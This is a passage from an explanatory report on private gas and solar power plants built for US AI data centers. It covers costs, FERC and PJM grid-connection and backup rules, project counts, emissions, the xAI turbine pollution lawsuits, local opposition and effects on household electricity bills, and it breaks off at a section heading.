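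Lazard's costs are much lower, at $51–129 per megawatt-hour for a new combined-cycle plant and $61–156 for solar with four hours of storage. But Lazard doesn't require a plant to supply a data center around the clock without the grid. It also assumes gas at $3.45 per million British thermal units, compared with $7.70 in the Colorado model. That difference alone raises a simple turbine's fuel cost from about $35 to $79 per megawatt-hour. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that comparing such averages directly across technologies is misleading.

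The case for paying more rests on the value of the chips. Newkirk and colleagues used a rental price of $2.40 an hour for each of 100,000 chips:

100,000 × $2.40 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.1 billion a year

Such a data center needs up to 131 MW. If its electricity cost $200 per megawatt-hour more than grid power, running at that level all year would add about $230 million. Starting one year earlier would pay for about nine years of this extra cost.

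This probably overstates the benefit. Rental income isn't profit, and a company that knows its power will be late can delay buying chips or install them elsewhere. Chip rental prices may also fall. But in the median location, solar power with batteries would still match the grid if a chip-hour were worth $1.61, a third less than Newkirk and colleagues assumed.

Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the value much higher. They estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $100 billion a year from customers, while its power plant costs about $5 billion. At that rate, revenue would cover the plant's cost in less than three weeks. The estimate depends on customers buying all the output at current prices, and SemiAnalysis sells research to companies in this market. Even a tenth of the revenue would cover the plant's cost in about six months.

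When they valued speed this way, Newkirk and colleagues found that solar power with batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of locations. If developers could get a gas plant running in three years instead of about four, solar would still be the cheapest in 55%. Yet developers are overwhelmingly ordering gas. One reason is that piston engines and rented turbines, which the model left out, can arrive much sooner than the gas plants it included. The solar design also needs about four acres per megawatt of panels and some equipment that isn't yet available on a large scale. The result is a good reason to consider solar, but it doesn't show that companies are wrong to choose gas.

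### Temporary and permanent plants

A temporary plant, often called bridge power, runs a data center until its grid connection is ready. xAI used one at its first Memphis site, and Crusoe is doing the same at the campus it built for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with ten turbines totaling 360 MW. The generators can later serve as backup, so the company doesn't have to buy diesel ones. S&P Global (2025) reported that Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, expected some of its smaller turbines to run almost constantly for about five years before others took over.

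A temporary plant can have fewer spare generators because training can tolerate interruptions, but its owner has less time to recover the cost. At $1,850 per kilowatt and 7.7% interest, the capital cost of a plant that runs constantly is about $21 per megawatt-hour if spread over 20 years and $82 if spread over three. Renting the machines, reselling them or keeping them as backup reduces that cost, so small units that fit on trucks have an advantage.

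A permanent plant has to provide everything the grid would otherwise supply, including spares, frequency control and repair crews on call. Caterpillar's engines, for example, need a partial overhaul after about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of nearly constant use. Many data center companies leave this work to specialists such as VoltaGrid, which owns and runs the engines and sells the electricity under a long contract. OpenAI's Shackelford County site uses VoltaGrid's engines.

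A data center that starts with temporary generators may later build permanent ones. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for its second Memphis-area data center as "temporary" equipment for up to a year, and in March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent ones. Other developers are using small engines as a bridge to their own large turbines instead of to the grid. Some equipment sellers advise customers never to connect to the grid, but Pandey and colleagues found that using on-site power as a bridge was one of the most popular strategies.

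## What happens when a private plant is connected to the grid?

A private plant with a grid connection can sell its surplus power, as Trump told Kudlow, but its owner first needs a connection study and federal authority to sell, and sometimes expensive upgrades. If the plant fails, the data center may suddenly need hundreds of megawatts from the public supply. Since February 2025, FERC has been considering who should pay to keep that power available.

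### Selling what is left over

"Anything they have left over, they'll sell it into the grid," Trump said of AI companies. Off-grid plants can't sell surplus power this way because they have no line to carry it away.

A connected plant needs a study because its output can overheat a line or, during a fault, send more current through a circuit breaker than the breaker can stop. PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. When the owner of an existing plant there wants to start supplying a data center, PJM checks for overheating, short circuits and instability in different seasons, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The owner pays for any upgrades and can't alter the site until the study is finished and the plant's amended connection agreement is in force.

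A company can reduce that cost by promising to send less power to the grid. In April 2026 FERC accepted PJM rules that let the company request a connection smaller than the full output of a plant serving a data center. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, PJM then bases the study and the upgrades on the smaller figure. A company that never expects to sell more than 100 MW from a 400 MW plant can request a 100 MW connection.

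The owner also needs authority to sell, and normally has to file its wholesale rates with FERC. Most sellers ask to charge market prices, and they have to show that they can't push those prices up on their own. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) confirmed that states can't regulate a plant's wholesale sale to a retail supplier, even if the supplier resells the power to the data center next door. But states do decide which plants may serve that data center.

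The company also can't count power it sells elsewhere toward the data center's own supply. Under PJM's definition, any output the owner sells elsewhere in a given hour isn't behind the meter in that hour. If a 400 MW plant sells 50 MW, only the other 350 MW can count.

Some surplus power won't be worth selling. At the gas price Lazard assumed, a simple turbine burns about $35 of fuel per megawatt-hour, so the owner would lose money selling at $30. At $60, selling 100 MW would bring in $6,000 an hour before costs. Using the same 100 MW to run AI chips would earn roughly $180,000 an hour at the rental price Newkirk and colleagues used. The company therefore has a strong incentive to fill its computer halls and leave little surplus. Trump's promise is most likely to hold in a data center's first years, while it is still filling up.

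### Who pays for the backup?

Suppose a 500 MW data center normally takes nothing from the grid because its own plant supplies all its power. If the plant shuts down automatically (trips), the data center can draw all 500 MW from the grid at once. The grid must already have the lines, transformers and power plants to supply that much. If the company pays for them only when it uses them, other customers cover the cost for the rest of the year.

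PJM's old rules allowed something close to that. PJM charges for transmission according to how much power a customer draws when demand in its area peaks, which may be a single hour of the year. A customer with generation behind the meter could subtract its own output from that amount, which the industry calls netting. The 500 MW data center would have paid nothing for network transmission as long as its plant was running at the peak.

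FERC approved netting in 2004 because it encouraged customers to run their own generators when power was scarce. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (18 December 2025) found that the rules were no longer reasonable, because a customer could subtract an unlimited amount of demand, PJM's planning didn't fully account for that demand, and the cost shifted to others.

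Industrial customers objected that power made and used on one site never enters the transmission system, so FERC had no authority to regulate it. FERC replied that it was regulating only how PJM calculates transmission charges, which is plainly a federal matter.

The industrial customers, joined by Amtrak, also argued that charging every site for full backup assumes that all their generators will fail at once, or during the system's peak. They have a point. If ten data centers each have a 500 MW plant that is out 5% of the time, and the plants fail independently, three or more will be out together only about 1% of the time. Backing up two plants would nearly always be enough, and would take 1,000 MW instead of the 5,000 MW needed to back up all ten.

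But gas plants don't always fail independently. In the winter storm of December 2022, nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out at the same time, and most of that was gas-fired. Sharing also does little to reduce the capacity needed on the local line to each site, which has to carry the site's whole demand whenever its plant is down. FERC replied that the industrial customers had confused the price of backup power with the price of transmission.

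Exelon and FirstEnergy, which own utilities in the region, objected that PJM's tariff, its rulebook of prices and conditions, already explained how to serve these customers. Under ordinary network service, a co-located data center pays for its whole demand and can draw power at any time. FERC thought this could lead to unnecessary power lines, because some data center operators are willing to limit how much power they draw. It decided to let each company choose how much grid service to buy, provided on-site equipment stops it from taking more.

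### Three new ways to use the grid

In its December order, FERC told PJM to offer co-located data centers three alternatives to immediate full network service. On 18 June 2026, FERC extended these options to data centers with generation behind the meter.

**Interim non-firm service** lets a company that wants full network service draw power before the required upgrades are finished. PJM supplies power when it can do so reliably and converts the customer to full service once the upgrades are done. It suits a company with a temporary plant that can run the data center whenever PJM cuts the supply.

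With **firm contract demand**, a company reserves a fixed amount of service for at least a year, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). PJM plans for that amount and buys capacity to match, but it doesn't have to supply the data center with more, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

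**Non-firm contract demand** lets a company use the grid only when the lines have room. PJM cuts power to these customers before firm ones, and before it uses its program for reducing demand ahead of an emergency. A data center that never intends to draw power from the grid can reserve 0 MW.

PJM wanted to make every co-located data center reserve enough service to cover its whole demand. FERC refused because that would defeat the purpose of letting companies promise to take less power from the grid. But it required PJM to put requests for firm contract demand through the same group studies as requests for network service, so a company that wants guaranteed backup must still go through the ordinary study process, even if its own plant is ready.

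The price of non-firm service caused another dispute. The owners of PJM's lines wanted the option to charge as much for it as for firm service. NOVEC, an electric cooperative in northern Virginia, warned that a discount would be a subsidy. It argued that where the grid had plenty of room, PJM would rarely cut service to these customers, and they could ask for firm service if that changed.

FERC sided with the data centers. It reasoned that an inferior service should cost less and that the income would lower other customers' bills, since the lines would otherwise go unused. A customer that wanted to switch to firm service would have to wait for a study and any upgrades. FERC's reasoning is convincing where the lines have spare capacity, but it would be less so if PJM came under pressure to expand the grid for customers who had chosen the cheaper service.

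Even a data center that reserves 0 MW benefits from being connected, because the grid helps keep its plant's frequency steady. FERC considered an extra charge for this but found too little evidence to justify one. Commissioner Chang (2026) supported the June order but was ready to revisit the matter if costs shifted to other customers.

A company that stays on network service can still use netting, but it can now subtract no more than 50 MW of demand at one site. A data center that needs 500 MW and has a 400 MW plant behind the meter would pay for at least 450 MW. FERC made an exception for some factories whose machinery stops when their generator stops, since they wouldn't suddenly need power from the grid.

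A larger exception keeps the old rules in place for on-site generation that had a contract on 18 December 2025, even if the plant wasn't running yet. FERC said construction contracts could qualify. The exception is fair to companies that invested under the old rules, but any costs those rules shift to other customers will continue until the contracts end.

### A 500 MW data center with a 400 MW plant

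Suppose a company co-locates a 500 MW data center with a 400 MW gas plant and reserves 100 MW of firm contract demand to make up the difference. Assume that transmission costs $50,000 per megawatt a year. (Actual prices vary between utilities' areas.)

| | Full network service | 100 MW of firm contract demand |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission charge | 500 MW, $25 million a year | 100 MW, $5 million a year |
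| Capacity PJM buys for the customer | Based on 500 MW | Based on 100 MW |
| Regulation and black start | Based on 500 MW | Based on 500 MW |
| Most it can draw if the plant trips | 500 MW | 100 MW |

The company saves $20 million a year on transmission. It still pays for two services based on its full demand: regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep the grid's frequency steady, and black start, the ability to restart the grid after a total blackout. FERC reasons that a connected data center relies on both, even when it isn't drawing power. The company also pays for the electricity it uses, the studies and possibly upgrades, along with administrative fees and some of the cost of congestion on the lines.

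If the plant trips, the data center's draw from the grid would jump from 100 MW to 500 MW unless something stopped it. The company has no right to the extra 400 MW, so its controls have to shut down that much computing or switch it to batteries and backup generators. FERC requires such controls for all three services because it doubted that fines alone would be enough. If the controls are what engineers call a special protection scheme, the site needs a second, separate scheme that can do the whole job if the first fails.

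The company can plan ahead for maintenance. S&P Global estimates that a combined-cycle plant is down for planned work 7% of the time, or about 26 days a year. Reserving 400 MW for those days would cost about $1.4 million at the firm price, and non-firm service should be cheaper. A breakdown is harder to cover, because the company would have to cut its load first and then ask PJM for service. It could reserve non-firm service all year, but PJM might have none to spare on the day the plant failed.

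If the controls didn't work and the data center drew 500 MW for five minutes, the company would owe a penalty for the whole hour. The penalty rate is twice the price of firm contract demand. If the owners of the lines simply divide the yearly price by the number of hours, the basic charge would be:

400 MW × 2 × $50,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $4,600

That is small compared with the roughly $730,000 an hour that the chips on those 400 MW could earn. The penalty rises for repeated violations, but suspension is a much stronger deterrent. PJM had proposed a "one strike and you're out" rule. FERC instead allowed suspension of the new services for up to 120 days after the first failure of the controls, and termination after the second. Losing 100 MW of computing for 120 days would cost over $500 million in chip rental at the same prices. The company could return to ordinary network service, but only after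 the necessary upgrades.

A company that chooses firm service also can't switch to non-firm service for five years and has to give 42 months' notice to leave, because PJM buys capacity for firm customers in advance.

PJM proposed to start all three services on 1 June 2029, almost three years after FERC's June 2026 order. It said it needed the time to rewrite its software and fit the new services into its capacity market. FERC called the issues "urgent in nature", asked PJM to reconsider and gave it until 17 August 2026 to explain whether any could start sooner. A 2029 start would be too late for many data centers now under construction, especially those whose owners chose private power to save time.

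### Six orders instead of one national rule

These details apply only to PJM. On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had used a rarely used power to propose rules to FERC, asking for standard national procedures for connecting large loads. These are customers, such as big data centers, whose demand is large enough to need its own grid study. Under his proposal, grid operators would study a data center and a nearby power plant together, since the combination might need fewer upgrades than either would alone.

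FERC agreed in April 2026 that it should act. On 18 June, instead of issuing a national rule, it issued separate orders requiring the six grid operators it regulates to defend their tariffs or propose changes. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said this would be faster than a rule, although one could follow later. The orders probably also carried less legal risk, because they rely mainly on FERC's established power over transmission service. Wright's department had asserted that FERC has authority over the connection of large loads, but FERC had declined to settle that question in December.

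But much of the country, including most of the Southeast, has no such grid operator. The law firm White & Case noted that FERC had left Wright's proposal open for possible action in those regions. For now, a company could face different rules for the same data center and private plant in Ohio and Georgia.

FERC's new order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), proposes to count any new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW on a high-voltage line as a large load. It calls for a clear application process, agreements that protect other customers from a data center's costs, and services for data centers that can limit their use of the grid. It also calls for rules for power plants close to a large load, such as no more than two substations away. Those rules could help companies that can't fit a plant on the same site as the data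 center.

Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states said the order failed to settle who would pay for upgrades to the wider network. FERC asked for more openness about those costs and for agreements to recover them, but disclosing the costs doesn't determine how customers will share them.

Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act, and described this as the agency's duty rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

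### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan

PJM had also been working on its own plan. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. Under its "bring your own new capacity" rules, new large loads without matching new generation could have been ordered to draw less power from the grid during a shortage. This was the closest any grid operator under FERC had come to the requirement Trump would announce later in October, though a data center could still have chosen not to build a plant if it accepted that risk.

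FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026, including the "bring your own new capacity" rules and a proposed interim service. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves "any other sale", especially retail sales, to the states, as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

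FERC objected to these cuts even though it had required PJM to offer services that also allow them. In the earlier case, it had rejected a similar argument from Exelon and FirstEnergy, which said that states should decide when to curtail retail customers. The difference seems to be consent, since a company chooses non-firm service and pays less for it, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed cuts on customers because of where their electricity came from.

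If there isn't enough power, someone has to go without, and it's reasonable to start with the newest and largest customers, who added demand without adding supply. Otherwise, a shortage could lead to blackouts for households. But two identical data centers strain the grid equally in a shortage if neither has a plant running, and PJM might have cut power only to the one whose owner hadn't paid for a plant elsewhere. A data center that had paid its utility for reliable service would also have good reason to complain if it were cut off.

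In March, FERC had denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have the authority to refuse large loads. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reported that PJM must identify shortages of generating capacity but doesn't have to fix them. Under FERC's decisions, PJM can't turn away the customers that would cause a shortage, or cut their power first because they brought no generation. That leaves much of the responsibility for shortages with the states.

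### Could FERC require companies to supply themselves?

The October decision makes it unlikely that FERC could require data centers to generate their own electricity. If a grid operator can't single out retail customers for power cuts on the grounds that they lack matching generation, FERC probably couldn't order those customers to build it. Congress could impose a requirement itself, as the GRID Act would.

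FERC can still make private power more attractive. Its new services reward companies for limiting their use of the grid, and faster studies could favor data centers that bring their own power plants. States have more freedom than FERC to require such plants, since they control retail service and decide which plants can serve a data center. But FERC noted in June that states can't use this authority to interfere with wholesale prices.

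The grid operators' replies to the June orders will show how far FERC is willing to go. On 16 November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). This is similar to what Wright had asked for and could shorten the wait for a company building both. Other operators focused on flexible demand, openness about costs and their own rules for customers that bring capacity. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) also emphasizes how much the plans differ.

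FERC's decision on the rules for bringing capacity will reveal the most about the prospects for Trump's idea. If FERC accepts them, it probably objected to PJM's version because of the forced cuts, and grid operators could still offer other advantages to encourage private plants. If it rejects them too, such incentives will have to come mostly from states and utilities. Others have 30 days to comment on the filings, so FERC is unlikely to decide before the middle of December.

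## How many private plants are being built, and what do they do to their neighbors?

By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 GW of private plants, but probably less than 4 GW was running. Most of the planned capacity would be gas-fired, and if developers built it all, the country's carbon dioxide emissions would rise noticeably. Nearby communities would get smog-forming pollution and noise, but also some jobs and tax revenue.

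### From announcement to electricity

Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects and data centers, published its first count on 3 February 2026, a week before the Kudlow interview. It found 46 data centers with plans for 56 GW of on-site power, about 30% of all data center capacity then planned in the United States. Its researchers traced orders for specific equipment at about two-thirds of the projects, which suggests those developers were serious.

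For an update in June, Cleanview went through hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, and checked satellite images for signs of building work. The list had grown to 59 data centers and about 90 GW, most of it still on paper:

| Status in June 2026 | Data centers | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
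| Running | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI's turbines in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, made up 1,498 MW of the running total, or three-quarters. The rest was Crusoe's 360 MW in Abilene, Texas, and a 132 MW plant at a data center in Sterling, Virginia.

*Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported on 21 October that running capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That works out to just under 4 GW running and about 4.4 GW under construction. Running capacity already exceeds the 2.8–3.2 GW that the firm had expected by the end of the year, though some of the increase may come from better detection. One of the largest operating plants, at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, had started up with almost no press coverage.

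Other trackers have somewhat different totals. In March, BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). BloombergNEF classed about 7.5 GW as under construction, far more than the 1.1 GW in the June table. The two firms probably define construction differently. Cleanview looks for work on the power plant itself, and separately reports about 7.8 GW at sites where any part of the data center is being built. At OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, for example, buildings were going up in the spring, but satellite images showed no generators.

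How much of the 100 GW gets built will depend partly on permits. In its June report, Cleanview expected between 5 GW and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027. New Mexico had blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Nebius was struggling to get an air permit from the state of New Jersey.

Developers announced most of these projects before Trump told Kudlow that he was "letting" companies build. They announced 48 of the 59 projects on the June list before 2026, and those 48 account for about 70% of the capacity. But only about 8% of the capacity was announced before January 2025, when Trump took office and first made the offer in public.

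### Two gas plants in West Texas

Pacifico Energy, an infrastructure company, is developing GW Ranch, a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, that would be larger than any now running in the United States. In August 2026, Cleanview identified Amazon as the customer by using satellite images to match three of its construction permits to the site. Amazon then confirmed that it was backing the plant, CTV News reported. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, reported that Amazon would pay the full cost of powering the data center.

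About 30 miles to the west, Chevron is planning its first power plant, Project Kilby, to supply Microsoft. Chevron (2026) announced a 20-year contract on 22 June. The schedule seems to have slipped already. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the plant could start as early as late 2027, but by June Quartz (2026) gave a start date of late 2028.

| | GW Ranch | Project Kilby |
|---|---|---|
| Data center company | Amazon | Microsoft |
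| Power plant developer | Pacifico Energy | Chevron, with the investment firm Engine No. 1 |
| Planned capacity | 7.65 GW from 35 gas turbines | 2.67 GW, all gas |
| Status | State air permit issued in early 2026 | Chevron's final investment decision due by the end of 2026 |
| First power | No date given | 2028 |

Kilby won't have a grid connection at first (Lee, 2026, *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas*). Amazon describes its site as "designed to transition to grid-connected service" when a connection becomes available. Until they are connected, neither plant will be able to sell its leftover electricity to the public, which Trump said such plants would be able to do.

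Gabriel Collins, a researcher at Rice University, told The Texas Tribune that plants like these two start up in stages over several years and might never reach full capacity. He calculated that GW Ranch at full output would burn 1–2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is 4–7% of 2025 production in the surrounding Permian Basin, one of the world's most productive gas regions.

### A gigawatt of gas for a year

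A 1 GW gas plant running flat out all year would generate 8.76 TWh, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide for every million British thermal units of heat. A simple turbine that turns 38% of the heat into electricity needs about 9 million of those units per megawatt-hour, so it emits about 0.48 metric tons:

8.76 million megawatt-hours × 0.48 tons ≈ 4.2 million tons a year

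The same electricity from other sources would compare as follows. The grid figure is the power industry's emissions in 2025, about 1,485 million tons, divided by the 4,430 TWh the country generated. The GW Ranch figure assumes that the plant runs at full capacity and emits 30 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, roughly its permitted limit.

| Source of 8.76 TWh | Tons per megawatt-hour | Total |
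|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant, 55% efficient | 0.33 | 2.9 million tons |
| Average US grid power | 0.34 | 2.9 million tons |
| GW Ranch at its permitted limit | 0.45 | 3.9 million tons |
| Simple gas turbine, 38% efficient | 0.48 | 4.2 million tons |

A data center with simple turbines therefore emits over 40% more than one using average grid power. But the average includes nuclear plants and wind farms that would run anyway. When a new data center connects to the grid, gas or coal plants usually supply the extra electricity at first. Coal plants emit about a ton per megawatt-hour, so in some regions a private gas plant could be cleaner than the power it replaces. That advantage would shrink over a decade or two as utilities built new plants to meet the demand, including some solar and wind.

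*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) estimates that 99 proposed plants on BloombergNEF's list, with a total capacity of 126 GW, would emit about 318 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 60% of full output. That level is plausible even if the data centers they power run constantly, because developers install many spare generators.

Not all of those plants will be built, as Day and Chediak acknowledge. At the same rates, the nearly 4 GW running in October would emit about 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less than 1% of the power industry's total. GW Ranch alone would add about 2% if it reached its permitted limit, though plants rarely do. These figures exclude the methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines, which also warms the climate.

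Amazon says it still intends to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. It is considering solar power and batteries at the site, and says it has helped bring about nearly 10 GW of carbon-free projects in Texas. If those projects average a third of their maximum output, they would produce about 29 TWh a year, compared with the 67 TWh a year that GW Ranch could generate.

### Smog and fine particles

Carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount wherever it comes from, while nitrogen oxides and fine particles do most of their harm downwind of the plant. Nitrogen oxides form when a flame is hot enough for the nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. They irritate the lungs, and in sunlight they help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometers across, so they can travel deep into the lungs, and researchers have linked them to heart and lung disease.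 Some come straight from the exhaust, and others form later in the air, partly from nitrogen oxides.

Plants usually control nitrogen oxides with a catalyst and ammonia, which turn the oxides into nitrogen and water. A little of the ammonia escapes and can form particles. Chevron plans to use this system at Kilby.

The harm a plant does to its neighbors depends as much on its location as on how much it pollutes. GW Ranch's permit lets it release more than 12,000 tons a year of regulated pollutants besides greenhouse gases, according to The Texas Tribune. That is a very large amount, but Pecos County has only about three people per square mile, so a much smaller plant in a suburb could harm more people.

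Texas approves some plants very quickly. On 23 December, Misae Gas Power applied for an air permit for 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. It received the permit 22 days later, presumably through one of the state's simpler procedures. That was within the four weeks Trump had promised, but the approval came from Texas officials. The permit allows the plant to emit 133 tons of particles and 10 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year.

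Fast approvals leave neighbors little time to object. In the small town of Blue, east of Austin, residents asked for a hearing on a 1.2 GW gas plant near a large Bitcoin mine. State officials refused and issued the permit at the same meeting. Travis Brown, a spokesman for the residents' group, told The Texas Tribune that it took officials "literally 45 seconds". Ohio passed a law in 2025 that lets behind-the-meter plants get approval in 45 days without public notice or a hearing, according to Cleanview.

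### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024, xAI brought mobile gas generators to Colossus, its first data center in Memphis, and its first chips were running by early September. Other developers noticed how much time this had saved. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy industry around it.

In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. xAI had applied for a permit for 15, and the county granted it that July. xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't need a permit.

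Air pollution measurements in Memphis have had mixed results. Tests commissioned by the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't cover ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data center had risen by 79%. The higher peak is a cause for concern, but it doesn't show how much more pollution residents breathed on an average day.

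The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, where xAI built a second gas plant for its Colossus 2 data center. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt from permits. The regulator reasoned that they were mobile because they sat on trailers and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that xAI says it relied on this advice.

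The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary on 14 April 2026. It alleged that they had installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that by April they had at least 27, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW. It estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A modern plant of that size with catalytic controls would emit about 100 tons.

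Tom's Hardware's later *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* put the alleged emissions much higher, at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.) Emitting that much at the rate in the original complaint would take nearly 1.5 GW of turbines, so the higher figure may include turbines added since April.

The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also asked for an emergency order to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. The NAACP's lawyers said xAI had added turbines even after it gave notice of the suit in February, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

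On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to end the case, citing national security and the government's authority over enforcement. The administration had promised companies quick approvals, and it was now trying to protect one of them from a lawsuit over operating without a permit. Judge Debra Brown refused the request on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found that the Clean Air Act does not let the government end a citizens' suit against the plaintiffs' wishes.

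xAI had made its own request to dismiss the case, and the judge rejected that on 30 October. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan and that the regulator's advice did not bind the court. xAI had also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such suits were unconstitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge disagreed on both points. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

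xAI has a reasonable complaint, since it asked the responsible agency and got the answer it wanted. But the neighbors had no part in that exchange. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls citizens' suits a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act. If other courts agree with Judge Brown, developers elsewhere will find it harder to avoid permits by leaving their turbines on trailers.

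Southaven residents have also sued xAI and SpaceX over noise in a proposed class action, accusing them of lowering home values and quality of life (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The companies have asked the court to throw out several claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

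Building a plant from many small machines makes the noise problem worse. Twenty-seven identical turbines are about 14 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as more than twice as loud. In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a neighbor would have to live about five times as far from 27 turbines as from one to hear the same level. The low hum also passes through walls more easily than higher sounds, and a plant that is a data center's main power supply runs all night.

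### Polls and moratoriums

Most Americans don't want a data center nearby. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% opposed having one in their area, the same share as in Heatmap News' polling, and Emerson College found 63% in July. The lower figure may reflect differences in question wording and samples rather than fading opposition. The polls were about data centers, not the private power plants that might come with them, which could reassure people worried about electricity bills but alarm those worried about asthma.

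Some states have responded by slowing data center development. New York adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers. Day and Chediak reported in August that Governor Greg Abbott had announced a pause in data center approvals in Texas, which has long welcomed developers and has more planned private gas power than any other state. Trump said the same month that communities opposing data centers were "making a mistake".

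A moratorium gives officials time to write rules on noise, water and emissions before companies spend billions of dollars on a site. But it does little to reduce the demand for computing, so some projects will move to places with weaker rules. The state that paused would then lose the tax revenue without reducing the country's emissions.

### What a community can gain

The best argument for hosting a data center and its power plant is money. Chevron expects Project Kilby to generate more than $10 billion in state and local taxes and support almost 2,000 jobs. Spread over the 20-year contract, the taxes would come to about $500 million a year. Reeves County, which would host the project, has fewer than 15,000 people, but its share is unclear because Chevron combines state and local taxes. Many of the jobs are probably in construction, since a finished gas plant needs few workers.

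Communities can also give away much of the tax revenue. Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year reduction in property taxes to attract Project Jupiter, according to Cleanview. Direct payments, such as those Amazon and Meta have pledged, are easier for residents to see, but they don't reduce air pollution or nighttime noise.

Some developers have changed their plans to reduce the harm. Both West Texas projects intend to use brackish groundwater that isn't fit to drink, which should leave more fresh water for nearby towns. Before Project Jupiter's plant was built, Oracle and its partner replaced the planned gas turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, partly because of local opposition. Cleanview reports that the fuel cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. In Southaven, where turbines are already running, the NAACP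 is still asking a court to order pollution controls.

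## Will private power plants keep household bills down?

Private power plants can keep some of the cost of data centers off household bills, but they are unlikely to make bills fall. They help most in regions that are short of generating capacity. They don't relieve the pressure on gas and turbine prices, and may add to it.

Trump has promised lower electricity prices as well as protection from higher ones. At the March signing, he said prices would be "actually going down" (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*). In July, he said the companies would have "a lot of electricity left over" and would put it into the grid (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). But when the companies signed the Pledge, electricity prices had risen 6.3% in a year (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump says deal on data centers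 will lower electricity prices*).

Leftover power could lower bills only if there were a lot of it in the right places. The private plants running nationwide in October had a total capacity of just under 4 GW, mostly to supply their owners. PJM alone fell 6.8 GW short of the capacity it wanted in its latest auction. If a tenth of the private capacity were spare, and all of that spare capacity were in PJM's region, it would fill about 6% of the gap.

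### How one large customer changes the average price

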